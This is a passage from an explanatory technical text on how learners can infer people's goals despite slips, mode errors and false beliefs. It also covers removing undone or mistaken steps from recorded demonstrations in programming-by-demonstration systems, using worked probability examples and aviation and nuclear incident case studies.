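The random-noise model remains useful partly because it is simple. It has one adjustable number, which does little harm if set wrong, and it needs no recordings of people's errors. Laidlaw and Dragan acknowledge that the model can predict accurately in new settings when people act almost optimally and data is scarce, and that it has helped robots assist people whose exact goals the robots did not know.

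The random-noise model is much safer than assuming that people never err. Skalse and Abate proved that a learner which assumes perfect behaviour has no guarantee of finding the right goal if that assumption is even slightly wrong. The random-noise model at least tolerates any pattern of errors in which the best action remains the most common.

Like the short-sighted driving described earlier, noise can make behaviour more informative. If errors become rarer as their consequences get worse, their frequency shows how much the driver wants to avoid them. Chan and colleagues proved that in some problems a noisy person's behaviour identifies the reward completely, while a perfectly rational person's behaviour reveals nothing about it. This benefit depends on errors actually becoming rarer as the consequences get worse. When a strong habit causes the errors, their frequency mostly reflects the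 strength of the habit.

Small errors of movement are the most natural use for the model. Suppose that somebody aims at the centre of a button and that the value of a click falls with the square of its distance $d$ from that point. The formula then gives

$$P(d) \propto e^{-\beta k d^2}$$

where $k$ sets how fast the value falls. This is the familiar bell curve centred on the target. If the clicks are independent, the average of 100 of them will typically be ten times closer to the target than a single click, so here more data does help.

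Even for clicks, the learner has to measure value correctly. The clerk who hit "Delete" missed "Save attachment" by a few millimetres, and danger from a neighbouring button doesn't make a hand steadier. A model that based value on consequences would therefore assign the slip almost no probability, while one based on distance from the intended button would predict such slips now and then. Neither would predict that clerks keep archiving a supplier's invoices without forwarding them, because those clerks hit the buttons they aim for but are following their old routine.

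## Mode errors and mistaken beliefs: acting correctly for the wrong situation

A person can carry out a plan exactly as intended, with no old routine interfering, and still get the wrong result because they are mistaken about the state of the system. Norman describes an experimental text editor in which typing added words to the document in text mode but gave the editor instructions in command mode. Someone who tried to insert the word "edit" while the editor was in command mode destroyed the whole manuscript, along with the means of undoing the damage.

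People can make mode errors without a computer. One person in Norman's examples heard the office phone ring, picked up the receiver and bellowed "Come in". In aircraft, mode errors can be fatal. Woods and colleagues discuss a 1992 airliner crash near Strasbourg, in which the pilot appears to have entered "33" to mean a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. The automatic system was in a different descent mode, where "33" meant 3,300 feet per minute. At 150 knots, an aircraft descending at 3.3 degrees loses about 880 feet per minute, so entering "33" in the wrong mode would make it descend nearly four times as fast as intended.

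### Between a slip and a mistake

Norman lists mode errors as slips, but they fit his definition badly, because the user of the text editor intended every keypress. He says that the intention and execution are both right in these cases, and that the fault lies in how the person has classified the situation. Woods and colleagues find the label problematic because the person has also lost track of what the device is doing. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter in the second edition of their book, treats mode errors as a joint breakdown that requires both a user who loses track of the mode and a system that interprets the same input differently in different modes.

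To a learner, a mode error resembles a slip because the result is not what the person wanted, so they will usually try to repair it if they notice. It also resembles a mistake, because the actions were deliberate and fit the situation the person believed they were in. Typing "edit" is good evidence that the user wanted that word in the document, and it correctly demonstrates how to insert a word in text mode, but it is a terrible demonstration of what to do in command mode.

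The learner therefore needs to know which mode the system was in, and the person's inputs don't always reveal it. Woods and colleagues describe a 1990 crash at Bangalore in which the pilot selected a lower altitude. Because the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude selected earlier, this also switched the automation to "open descent", a mode that controls speed by raising or lowering the nose instead of adjusting engine thrust. The pilot could activate this mode in at least five ways, three of which did not involve choosing it. A log of button presses would show only that the pilot had selected an altitude.

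The log should also include what the screen showed about the mode. Sarter's overview of some twenty years of research, *Investigating Mode Errors on Automated Flight Decks*, lists poor feedback and inadequate understanding of the automation among the main causes of these errors. The learner should consider a mode error more likely if the only sign of the mode was a small label in a corner.

### Four keys under two beliefs

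Suppose that in the editor's command mode, "e" selects the whole document, "d" deletes the selection and "i" starts inserting text.

| Key pressed | Effect in text mode | Effect in command mode |
|---|---|---|
| e | Adds "e" | Selects the whole document |
| d | Adds "d" | Deletes it |
| i | Adds "i" | Starts inserting text |
| t | Adds "t" | Adds "t" |

In text mode, the user gets the word "edit". In command mode, the user gets a document that consists of the letter "t".

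A learner sees these four keypresses in command mode and has to infer what the user wanted. The following numbers are invented. Before seeing the keys, the learner considers the user 1,000 times as likely to want to insert "edit" as to want to replace the document with "t". Users misjudge the mode 2% of the time. They also press the wrong key 2% of the time, with each of the 40 other keys equally likely, so any particular wrong key has a probability of 0.0005. The user doesn't look at the screen until the end.

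| Explanation | Calculation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted "edit" and believed the editor was in text mode | 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴ | 18.4 |
| Wanted "edit", knew the mode and pressed four wrong keys | 1,000 × 0.98 × 0.0005⁴ | 0.00000000006 |
| Wanted to replace the document with "t" and knew the mode | 1 × 0.98 × 0.98⁴ | 0.90 |

The mode error has a probability of about 95%, and the wish to replace the document accounts for nearly all the rest. A learner that allows for random slips but not for a misjudged mode would conclude, with odds of about 15 billion to 1, that the user wanted to replace the document, because its only other explanation is random slips.

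Random noise fits this case badly. Under random noise, each wrong key is a separate accident, and four separate accidents would hardly ever spell an English word. A mode error requires only one misjudgement, however long the user goes on typing. Every later action is wrong in the same way and would make sense in the other mode. The standard random-noise model fits even worse than this simple version because it makes errors rarer as their consequences get worse.

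### False beliefs that last

A mode is a state that designers built into the system. *State Misinterpretation in Flight Crew Behaviour* (Baxter, 2000) studies a broader class of error than mode errors, in which operators mistake an unfamiliar state for one they recognise. One of its examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania.

A relief valve had stuck open and the reactor was losing cooling water. An indicator seemed to show that the valve was closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Bubbles of steam had also raised the water level in one part of the system. The operators had learned in training that too much water was dangerous, so they shut down the pumps that were replacing the lost water. According to Baxter, the reactor would have cooled by itself if they had done nothing.

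Shutting down the pumps would have been sensible if the reactor had too much water, but it had too little, so the shutdown was disastrous. A learner given the true state and a model of error that included only random noise could hardly account for the shutdown except by inferring that the operators wanted to damage the reactor.

Baxter distinguishes errors like this from capture errors, because the operators consciously chose an action for a situation that did not exist. Such misreadings are too common for a learner to ignore, at least in emergencies. Baxter counts 19 of them in the 99 simulated emergencies that Woods studied in 1984.

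### Inferring beliefs and preferences together

To interpret such actions, a learner has to infer what the person believed as well as what they wanted. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe a person by five quantities and infer them all from a sequence of actions $a_{0:T}$:

$$P(\theta \mid a_{0:T}) \;\propto\; P(a_{0:T}\mid\theta)\,P(\theta), \qquad \theta = \big(p(s),\, U,\, Y,\, k,\, \alpha\big)$$

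Here $p(s)$ is the person's belief about the state of the world, $U$ is how much they value each outcome, and $k$ is how strongly they prefer immediate rewards. $Y$ specifies whether they have this bias and, if so, whether they foresee its effects. $\alpha$ sets the amount of random noise. The person chooses actions that look good given their beliefs, which may be false.

In the test problem, someone walks through a small neighbourhood to find lunch. The short way to a vegetarian café goes past a doughnut shop, and the person takes a longer way that avoids it. They may be avoiding temptation, or they may have wanted noodles from a shop on the longer route without knowing that it was closed. The model links whether the person likes noodles to whether they believed the noodle shop was open. The route suggests that they like noodles if they were confident that the shop was open, but it provides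 no evidence about noodles if they did not think it was open.

Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain this route, and another 31 to explain why someone took the short way and ended up in the doughnut shop. In both cases, the three kinds of explanation people gave most often were the three the model ranked highest. Explanations based on false beliefs or simple preferences ranked above those based on temptation.

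In another experiment, 50 people saw someone choose the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The model estimated a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, because temptation could explain the doughnuts. A version without temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of the participants, 54% chose the café, but the margin of error was 7 percentage points, so they could have been evenly split. The result suggests that people don't simply count choices, but not that they can reliably detect a hidden preference. Evans and colleagues had no independent record of what the walkers wanted, because the walkers were fictional. They list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority.

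Later work has adopted the idea only partly. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a formula for jointly inferring a person's goal and belief history, but then assumes that the person knows the true state, so only the observer can be ignorant. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) uses the random-noise model and acknowledges that it covers only unsystematic deviations. Neither method would identify the text editor user's error.

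### What users think the controls do

A person may know the state of a system and still be wrong about how it responds. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, assume that users choose well according to an inaccurate idea of what their actions do. The value of an action becomes

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat T(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

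where $R$ is the immediate reward, $V(s')$ is the value of the next state $s'$ and $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards. The difference from the usual model is $\hat T$, which gives the next state that the user expects instead of the one that will really follow. The program first estimates $\hat T$ from tasks with known goals. It then uses this estimate to infer what the user wants in new tasks.

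In one simulation, the user moved a point towards a target with the arrow keys. The keys changed the point's acceleration, but the user believed that they set its speed and that the point had no inertia, so it kept overshooting. The program correctly inferred both false beliefs from the user's failures.

In another simulation, the user had mixed up the direction keys. A standard learner inferred the wrong goals, while one that first estimated the user's beliefs then inferred the goals accurately. A learner that tried to infer beliefs and goals at the same time did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method.

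Reddy and colleagues then tested 12 people on *Lunar Lander*, the spacecraft game. Each person played 45 rounds alone and 45 with assistance. The players tended to crash as if they underestimated gravity, and the program found that their actions would have been closer to ideal in a slower version of the game. When assisting, it calculated where a player's action would have taken the craft in that slower version, then selected the action that would bring the craft closest to that point in the real game.

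| | Alone | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per minute | 18 | 84 |
| "I landed between the flags" (1 to 7) | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| "My actions were carried out" (1 to 7) | 4.83 | 5.50 (not a reliable difference) |
| "My intended actions were carried out" (1 to 7) | 2.75 | 5.25 |

Assisted players landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). The last two rows show that the players themselves distinguished what they had pressed from what they had wanted to happen.

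The program that assisted each player had learned from earlier players. It later inferred the same false belief from that player's own games, so the players apparently shared it.

The experiment is weaker evidence that the players literally held a false belief. With assistance, the craft moved 30% more slowly on average, which also gave the players more time to react. Reddy and colleagues suggest that some users may know how a system works but plan with a simpler version of it because the real one is too hard to think through.

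Their method also assumes that the user's idea of the system doesn't change, but people usually learn from their failures. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a person who starts out acting badly and improves. They prove that some methods can infer such a person's preferences with guaranteed accuracy, and that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

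### Looking only a few steps ahead

Poor planning can spoil a whole task even when all the person's beliefs are true. In the model by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, which the gems and keys puzzle comes from, an agent considers only a limited number of positions when it searches for a plan. The limit varies at random, with medium values the most likely. The agent follows the partial plan it has found, and plans again when it reaches the end or something unexpected happens.

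A program that uses this model can interpret backtracking. In one sequence, the agent picked up a key and seemed to be after the yellow gem, then turned back for a second key that it needed to reach the blue one. Eight people who watched this switched their guess from yellow to blue, and the program's estimate shifted the same way. A random-noise learner still rated yellow as more likely, because under random noise an agent is fairly likely to undo its earlier steps. Across ten sequences, the program's estimates correlated with people's at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the random-noise learner. This was only a pilot study, but the random-noise learner had the advantage of using the agent's full path in advance.

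Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also recorded five people solving the puzzles themselves. Three quarters of the way through, the program's best guess was right for 79% of the gem puzzles, which had three possible goals, and 73% of the word puzzles, which had five.

Alanqary and colleagues, who extended this model, suggest that how far someone gets before correcting an error helps show whether it was a slip or a bad plan. Someone who takes one step out of the house and turns back for their keys may have made a slip. If they get as far as the bus stop before turning back, a bad plan is more likely. In the word puzzles, correcting a bad plan took only one or two actions, and the random-noise model matched people's judgements well. Modelling the person's planning seems to matter most when an error lasts.

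A short-sighted planner can look just like someone with a false belief. A person may walk up to a locked door without a key because they didn't plan that far ahead or because they thought the door was unlocked. Their behavior in the next puzzle may show which explanation is right. Someone who has learned that such doors are locked should fetch a key first, while a short-sighted planner may repeat the error.

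### Beliefs that could excuse anything

All these methods give the learner more ways to explain an action, and with enough freedom it could explain any action. In an extreme example from Reddy and colleagues, a learner that sees only one task can suppose that the user believes every action leads straight to the target. All actions would then look equally good to the user, so that belief would explain any behaviour. This is another version of the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified.

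The same thing can happen with the text editor. Suppose the learner thinks the user is equally likely to believe that typing "edit" saves the document, prints it or closes it. The keypresses then fit all three goals equally well, so the learner cannot infer the user's goal from them.

Reddy and colleagues constrained the inferred beliefs in two ways. They collected demonstrations of several tasks, so that one set of beliefs had to explain the user's behaviour in all of them. They also assumed that users expect an action to do what another available action really does, as when someone confuses left with down. This assumption helped when a simulated user had mixed up the keys in the same way everywhere, but its effect varied when the confusion differed from place to place.

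For the editor, the learner should concentrate on confusions that the software makes likely. A user can easily mistake one of its two modes for the other, but nothing about the editor would lead a user to think that typing "edit" prints the document.

### When the person finds out

Someone with a false belief acts consistently with it until something contradicts it, then changes everything that depended on it. The user looks up, sees that the document has gone and stops, then opens a saved copy, switches to text mode and types "edit" again, with the same goal but a different belief about the mode.

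Suppose users do this after 70% of mode errors, but 0.5% of the time when they meant to replace the document with "t". When a user does this, the odds in favour of a mode error rise from about 20 to 1 to about 2,900 to 1. Random slips would continue at much the same rate, and practice would usually reduce errors more gradually.

The learner should allow beliefs to change only when the person could have received new information. If it can assume a change between any two actions, it can explain any behaviour. The log therefore needs to include messages, alarms and visible results as well as the person's actions. Woods and colleagues use the term "automation surprise" for cases in which a system seems to act independently of its operator, and the operator's beliefs could plausibly change at such a moment.

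The discovery may come too late or not at all. The Bangalore crew realised what had happened only ten seconds before impact. At Three Mile Island, the pipe leading from the valve was 50 degrees hotter than normal, but the operators put this down to leftover heat. Crews rarely catch their own wrong diagnoses, so a learner can't treat a lack of surprise as proof that a belief was true.

The clerk who files invoices by date of arrival could continue for months without noticing the mistake. If a colleague then explains the firm's rule, the clerk will probably file every late invoice under the month printed on it from then on, and may also move some of the old ones. A learner with recordings from before and after the conversation can see which rule the clerk adopted after being corrected.

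## Removing undone steps in programming by demonstration

Unlike a false belief, which may leave no trace, an undo appears in the log. The obvious response is to delete both the undo and the step it reversed before learning from the recording. This matters a great deal in programming by demonstration, where a system builds a program by generalising from a user's recorded actions. Users seldom want to demonstrate a task more than once or twice, and with so few examples one bad step can stop the system from learning anything.

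### Keeping every program that fits

Macro recorders are the crudest form of programming by demonstration. They replay the same keystrokes every time, so they can't give each line of a shopping list a different number. *Programming by demonstration using version space algebra* (Lau, Wolfman and colleagues, 2001) describes SMARTedit, a text editor that can number the lines. It treats each action as a function that turns one state of the editor into the next. The state is the text, the cursor position, the clipboard and any highlighted text.

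Usually many functions could have produced a recorded change, and SMARTedit keeps all of them. This set is called a version space:

$$VS_{H,D} = \{h \in H : h(i) = o \ \text{ for every } (i,o) \in D\}$$

$H$ is the set of all functions that SMARTedit can express. $D$ is the list of recorded examples, each with the state $i$ before an action and the state $o$ after it. Every new example removes the functions that would have given a different result.

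For example, a user wants to delete all the comments from the source code of a web page, and starts by moving the cursor to the first one. This could mean moving to row 4, column 21, forward 42 characters, to just after the word "sample", or to the next marker that opens a comment. SMARTedit also considers fragments of words, and its designers gave strings of five characters the highest initial probability. Its first guess for the second comment is therefore to stop after the next "ample", with a probability of 36%. The user rejects this and accepts the second guess, the comment marker, which has a probability of 26%. SMARTedit then discards the rules about "sample", "ample" and row numbers. At the third comment, it moves to the right place with a probability of 93%.

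Lau and colleagues tried SMARTedit on 30 repetitive editing tasks, and it learned 18 of them from one or two demonstrations. One of the researchers gave the demonstrations, so these figures show how fast the method learns from a careful expert but provide little evidence of how it handles errors.

### How one pixel can empty the set

Using a version space amounts to setting the probability of a slip to zero in the invoice calculation. If a recorded step contradicts the right program, the learner discards that program for good. If the step also contradicts every other program, none remain and the version space collapses.

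Creswick and Novstrup (2010), in *Error-Tolerant Version Space Algebra*, give the example of someone who blacks out the same area in a series of images of different sizes. Suppose the first image is 400 pixels wide and the user draws a rectangle whose left edge is 40 pixels from the left. At least four rules for placing that edge fit this demonstration, but they give different positions in the second image, which is 800 pixels wide.

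| Rule for the left edge | Position it predicts in the second image |
|---|---|
| 40 pixels from the left | 40 |
| 10% of the width from the left | 80 |
| 360 pixels from the right | 440 |
| 160 pixels left of the centre | 240 |

The user has the 10% rule in mind but starts the rectangle at 81. None of the rules predicts 81, so the set is empty. The other three sides may be perfect, but the learner can't draw a rectangle without a rule for its left edge, so the set of possible programs is empty too. If the user had started the rectangle one pixel further left, the learner would have identified the right rule.

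SMARTedit avoids some collapses because it learns from states and ignores individual keypresses. If the user overshoots a word and moves the cursor back, SMARTedit uses only the final position. If they mistype a word, backspace and type it again, it uses only the finished text.

A separate command that the user undoes is more of a problem. SMARTedit uses the first change in each demonstration to learn the first action of the program, the second change to learn the second action, and so on. Suppose the user deletes the wrong line in the second demonstration and then undoes the deletion. If the log records both events, every later action in that demonstration is two places later than it should be. The learner then can't find a function that fits both demonstrations, because no single function moves the cursor in the first and deletes text in the second.

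### Taking undone steps off a stack

The simplest cleaning algorithm uses a stack, a list in which items are added and removed only at the top. The program goes through the recording in order and puts each action on the stack. When it reaches an undo, it removes the action at the top. The actions left on the stack at the end are the cleaned recording.

In this example, the clerk enters the amount of an invoice in a spreadsheet.

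| Step | Recorded event | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Select cell C7 | Select C7 |
| 2 | Type 4,150 | Select C7; type 4,150 |
| 3 | Undo | Select C7 |
| 4 | Type 1,450 | Select C7; type 1,450 |
| 5 | Make the cell bold | Select C7; type 1,450; bold |
| 6 | Undo | Select C7; type 1,450 |
| 7 | Format the cell as currency | Select C7; type 1,450; currency |
| 8 | Save | Select C7; type 1,450; currency; save |

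Four of the eight events remain, and they form a sensible procedure. The clerk swapped two digits in step 2. The bold type may have been a slip or something the clerk tried and disliked. People undo actions for several reasons, but the algorithm doesn't have to identify the reason here, because neither step belongs in the procedure. It should still keep a copy of the steps it removes, since a rejected action and its replacement are good evidence of what the clerk wanted.

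### Where the stack goes wrong

Redo is the easiest failure to fix. If the clerk makes a cell bold, undoes it and then presses redo, the cell ends up bold, but the algorithm has removed the step. It needs a second stack for the actions it removes, so that a redo can put the latest one back. Most programs empty their redo list when the user does something new, and the algorithm has to do the same with its second stack.

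The algorithm also assumes that undo reverses the latest recorded event, which is often false. Suppose the clerk types 4,150, selects the next cell, notices that the amount is wrong and presses undo. Many spreadsheets don't treat selecting a cell as an action to undo, so they remove the 4,150, but the algorithm removes the selection and keeps the wrong amount. One undo may also reverse several recorded events, as when a recorder logs the five keystrokes in "4,150" separately and the spreadsheet removes them all at once.

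Ordinary undo lets users go back only in sequence. Su, Paris and colleagues wanted to overcome this limit in drawing software in *Interactive Visual Histories for Vector Graphics* (2009). Some programs offer selective undo, which reverses an earlier action and keeps the later ones. In a shared document, undo may reverse the user's own last change even though a colleague has edited something since. In both cases, taking the latest action off the stack removes the wrong one. The best solution is for the program to report exactly what it reversed, because the word "Undo" alone in a log doesn't identify the action.

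The clerk may fix an error by hand, without using undo, by backspacing over a wrong amount or dragging a file back out of the wrong folder. The undo stack then keeps both the error and the repair, and the learned program will drag every invoice into the wrong folder and out again.

Some actions can't be undone. If the clerk sends an email to the wrong supplier and then presses undo in the spreadsheet, the spreadsheet reverses its own last change. An algorithm with one stack for both programs would remove the email from the record, though the supplier has already received it. The clerk corrects the mistake by sending a second email asking the supplier to ignore the first. Both messages stay in the recording, and a program that replayed it would send both every month.

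The hardest case is an undone step that showed the user information they needed later. Suppose the clerk sorts the register by supplier to see the last reference number, undoes the sort and types the next number, 2087. Once the algorithm removes the sort, the recording no longer shows where the number came from, and a learner might conclude that the clerk always types 2087. *What Were You Thinking?* (Gervasio and Murdock, 2009) studies a similar gap, where a demonstration depends on mental steps that no recorder can observe, and uses a knowledge base to infer the missing links. Here, removing the sort would create the gap. A sensible precaution is to check whether anything the user typed later had first appeared on the screen during the undone step.

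### Comparing states instead of commands

Several of these problems come from relying on the undo command, when what matters is whether the user reversed the effect. A learner could test this directly. Let $s_k$ be the state of the program after event $k$, and let $\sigma$ pick out the parts of the state that matter for the task. If

$$\sigma(s_i) = \sigma(s_j) \quad \text{with } i < j,$$

the learner removes events $i+1$ to $j$, because together they changed nothing of importance. In the spreadsheet example, the state after step 3 matches the state after step 1, and the state after step 6 matches the state after step 4, so the test removes the same four events as the stack. It would also work if the clerk had cleared the cell by hand or dragged a file back to where it came from.

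Choosing $\sigma$ is difficult. If it includes the clock or the scroll position, hardly any two states will match. If it covers only the spreadsheet, sending an email leaves $\sigma$ unchanged and the learner will delete that step. Printing a document doesn't change the document, and neither does opening an invoice to read the amount and then closing it. Both may be essential steps, as were the guide lines that SketchUp users drew and later erased. A match therefore suggests a repaired error but doesn't prove one, and before deleting any steps the learner should check whether they produced a printout, sent a message or revealed new information.

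The test also misses repairs that never return to the earlier state. If the clerk types 1,450 over 4,150, the cell is never empty again. If the clerk files an invoice in the wrong folder, types the amount and then moves the invoice, no two states match because the amount has been added. The learner could handle these cases by replaying the recording without the suspected error on a copy of the files and checking that it ends in the same state. This requires a safe place to run the program, and it still can't show whether the clerk needed a step for the information it provided.

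The most extreme version of this approach compares only the beginning and end of the whole demonstration. Lau and colleagues describe an older system, Editing by Example, that did this. It removes any error that the user repaired, but it also removes the intermediate states that allow SMARTedit to learn more complicated edits.

### Allowing for an unsteady hand

Removing undone steps can't help the user who drew the rectangle one pixel out, because they didn't notice the error and so didn't undo it. Creswick and Novstrup instead changed the learner to use an error-tolerant version space, which keeps a rule as long as its prediction is within a fixed distance of what the user did.

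With a tolerance of two pixels, the first rectangle in the example could have started anywhere from 38 to 42 pixels from the left, or 9.5% to 10.5% of the width, and the second anywhere from 79 to 83, or 9.875% to 10.375%. The second percentage range lies within the first, so the set shrinks to that narrow band around the correct rule. The rule of 40 pixels from the left is off by 41 pixels in the second image, so the learner discards it.

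Tolerating errors slows learning. In simulations with random errors, the tolerant learner needed an average of 13 examples to reach acceptable accuracy, compared with two for an ordinary version space given perfect demonstrations. Creswick and Novstrup found that four or five were usually enough when they used their own tool for blacking out parts of images. The ordinary version space was hardly usable, though, because rounding made it collapse in more than 90% of trials even with perfect demonstrations. For example, 10% of 405 pixels is 40.5, but users can only draw whole pixels.

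Oddly, the method learns most from the least accurate demonstrations. On an 800-pixel image, rectangles that start at 78 and 82 leave 80 as the only possible starting point, because the first allows 76 to 80 and the second allows 80 to 84. Two perfect rectangles at 80 leave everything from 78 to 82. Repeating the same demonstration adds no information, whereas averaging more demonstrations would steadily reduce random errors. Creswick and Novstrup expected a probabilistic version to solve this. Their claim that the results always stay within the tolerance can't be true of every proportional rule, because an edge drawn two pixels too far right on a 400-pixel image may become eight pixels too far right on a 1,600-pixel one.

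The approach suits settings that lie on a scale, such as positions, volume levels or times in a video. It would not have helped with the clerk's click on "Delete", because deleting an email and saving its attachment are not nearby points on any scale. Lau and colleagues suggested the more general remedy of making a contradicted program less likely without eliminating it. They left this for future work because the learner would have to keep track of far more programs.

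### Letting the author repair the program

A third approach is to show people what the system has recorded or learned and let them correct it. SmallStar, an early system described in *Watch What I Do*, a 1993 collection on programming by demonstration, made no inferences. The user recorded a task and then edited a text version of it, adding the loops and conditions by hand. *A Visual Language for Browsing, Undoing, and Redoing Graphical Interface Commands* (Kurlander and Feiner, 1989) describes Chimera, a drawing program that showed the history of a session as a comic strip. Users could go back through the panels and change what they had done.

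Chen and Weld (2008) presented CHINLE, a system built to handle errors in training, in *Recovering from errors during programming by demonstration*. It generates a learning system for an application from a formal description of its interface. Fritz and Gil explain in *A Formal Framework for Combining Natural Instruction and Demonstration for End-User Programming* that CHINLE displays the possible versions of a procedure and lets users discard individual steps or add examples to support the version they want. A user who demonstrated one wrong step can therefore remove it without starting again. Fritz and Gil object that users can't specify the overall structure of the program, such as its loops.

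Creswick and Novstrup think CHINLE works well when people can easily recognise the bad demonstration, but they doubt that anyone would spot a one-pixel error in a list. Neither paper gives the number of errors CHINLE's users found. The clerk would probably recognise the click on "Delete" and would certainly not object to "April".

If an author deletes a spurious step and then gives another demonstration, a learner that refits to all the recordings will put the step back, because the first recording still contains it. Oblinger, Castelli and Bergman (2005), in *Augmentation-Based Learning*, solved this problem by giving edits priority. After an edit, their algorithm keeps only the stretches of the old recordings that agree with the edited procedure. When it learns from new demonstrations, it may add steps and connections but never remove any, so it can't undo the author's work.

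This also preserves the author's errors. If the author makes the same slip in a later demonstration, the algorithm has to fit the slip too, so the spurious step can return as an extra branch that only another edit will remove. Oblinger and colleagues illustrate the method with two typical uses, which show how it works but not how reliably authors find the steps that need deleting. They also assume that anyone who edits a procedure knows a little programming or scripting, which programming by demonstration was meant to make unnecessary.

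Adept, another system of this kind, at first made people finish the demonstration before they could edit it. In evaluations, users wanted more feedback while the system was learning and more freedom in how they worked. *How to serve soup* (2011) describes a redesign that keeps a "soup" of alternative procedures, applies each edit to all of them and suggests repairs where an edit causes trouble. It ends with a plan for testing the redesign but reports no results from it.

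### Why people did not use these systems

By 2008, researchers had published many papers on programming by demonstration (PBD), but none of the technology was in wide use. In *Why PBD Systems Fail*, Lau (2008) drew on SMARTedit and two later systems and put much of the blame on usability.

The first complaint was about collapse, in which SMARTedit made no predictions and the user had to start again. This happened if the user made an error in a demonstration or wanted something that SMARTedit couldn't express, and the user couldn't tell which had happened. In a study with six computer science students, Lau and colleagues found that the main fault was the lack of an undo with several levels. Without one, a student who accidentally accepted a wrong guess could cause a collapse and lose all the training so far.

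People also wanted to correct the learned program directly. Sheepdog, a system for computer support staff, didn't allow this, so they had to record the task again and retrain it. They couldn't read its procedures either, and the administrators it was meant for worried that one might wipe a client's hard disk. SMARTedit did show its instructions, but it described making text bold as "set the CharWeight to 1". Early versions of Sheepdog also treated everything on the screen as part of the task, so an unexpected instant message could make a procedure fail.

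CoScripter, which automates tasks on the web, went furthest towards solving this. It records a task as an editable list of steps in nearly ordinary English, so users can remove an undone step by deleting its line. But when CoScripter misinterpreted a step halfway through a script, it could carry on and report success without completing the task, and few users watched closely enough to notice.

Finally, the benefit was often too small. People had to start, teach and supervise the system, so short tasks were quicker to do by hand. In the student study, SMARTedit began to save time only after about 15 repetitions, or five for the two researchers who knew it well. An hour lost to a collapsed version space would cancel the time saved on many such tasks.

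Lau's evidence comes from user studies and informal feedback on systems that Lau helped build, so it can't establish which of these problems mattered most. Later successes fit the account fairly well. Gulwani, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2015) call Flash Fill, a feature of Microsoft Excel 2013, a first mass-market product in this area. Flash Fill completes a column of text from a few finished examples rather than recorded actions, so typing errors that the user fixes before finishing a cell don't affect it. *MIWA* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used recorded demonstrations but let the user and the system share control of web automation. It halved the time people needed and gave them more confidence in the resulting script.

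### What is left after cleaning

The stack algorithm removes "Delete" and "Undo" from the clerk's first recording and keeps the other six events. This improves the recording because the email no longer disappears and comes back, but the tick is still missing and the invoice is still in the April folder.

Cleaning removes errors that the demonstrator noticed and repaired before the recording ended. Most of these will be slips. It can also remove a mistake if the demonstrator sees a bad result and undoes the steps that caused it. An unnoticed slip stays in the recording, as does a lapse that nobody remembered in time, because there is no entry to delete and no return to an earlier state.

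Unnoticed mistakes are worse because they don't make the version space collapse. Suppose the clerk gives a second demonstration, with an invoice dated 3 May that arrives on 4 May, and files it under "May". The rule "file by date of arrival" fits both recordings. The firm's rule, "file by printed date", fits only the second, so the learner discards it and settles on the wrong rule with no sign of trouble. *Programming by Demonstration Framework applied to Procedural Math Problems* (Andersen, Gulwani and Popović, 2014) describes a system that makes good use of this by learning pupils' incorrect arithmetic procedures from records of their work. A pupil who always takes the smaller digit from the larger will write 52 − 38 = 26, and is consistent enough for the system to learn the method as a program. A teacher can use that program to see what the pupil has misunderstood, but only because the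 teacher already knows that the answer is 14.

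## Comparing several demonstrations of the same task

A mistake recurs for as long as the person holds the belief behind it, so the pupil's faulty method gives the same wrong answer to 52 − 38 every time. A slip of the pen would probably not recur, because slips tend to vary from one performance to the next. A learner with several recordings of a task can use this difference to tell slips from mistakes.

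Suppose a learner watches the clerk file three late invoices, each in the folder for the month it arrived, which is the wrong folder. The numbers are again invented. The clerk puts an invoice in that folder by accident 2% of the time. There is a 5% chance that the clerk has the filing rule wrong, and a clerk with the wrong rule follows it 98% of the time.

| Late invoices in the arrival month's folder | A slip every time | One false belief | Odds in favour of the belief |
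|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.049 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.02² = 0.0004 | 0.05 × 0.98² = 0.048 | 120 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.02³ = 0.000008 | 0.05 × 0.98³ = 0.047 | 5,900 to 1 |

As with the four keys typed in command mode, one false belief explains all three folders, whereas slips would require a separate accident each time.

However, repetition doesn't help distinguish a mistake from a correct action. If the firm did file by date of arrival, a clerk who knew this would also produce the three recordings with probability 0.98³, so the recordings don't change the odds that the clerk is mistaken rather than right. The learner can infer that the clerk meant to choose "April", but not whether "April" was correct.

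A repeated action may also be a matter of style. Laidlaw and Dragan simulated people carrying apples round an obstacle to a basket, and many of them had a side they usually took. After a few steps, a learner could predict which way a person would go next time, but would be wrong to conclude that the task requires going that way.

### Slips that come back

Capture errors recur because the old routine persists, and a badly placed button can cause the same person to slip twice. The figure of 0.000008 is therefore too low whenever one slip makes the next more likely.

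Engineers who assess the safety of nuclear power plants have a standard correction for this, from a 1983 handbook method called THERP. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, write its five equations as one:

$$P(F_N \mid F_{N-1}) = \frac{a + (100-a)\,k}{100}$$

Here $k$ is the ordinary probability of failing at an action, $F_{N-1}$ is a failure at the action before it, and $a$ is the degree of dependence, from 0% to 100%. The next table applies the formula to the three invoices. It assumes that $k = 0.02$ and that each slip depends only on the previous one.

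| Dependence in THERP | Chance of a slip after a slip | Three slips | Odds in favour of a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (0%) | 0.02 | 0.000008 | 5,900 to 1 |
| Low (5%) | 0.069 | 0.000095 | 490 to 1 |
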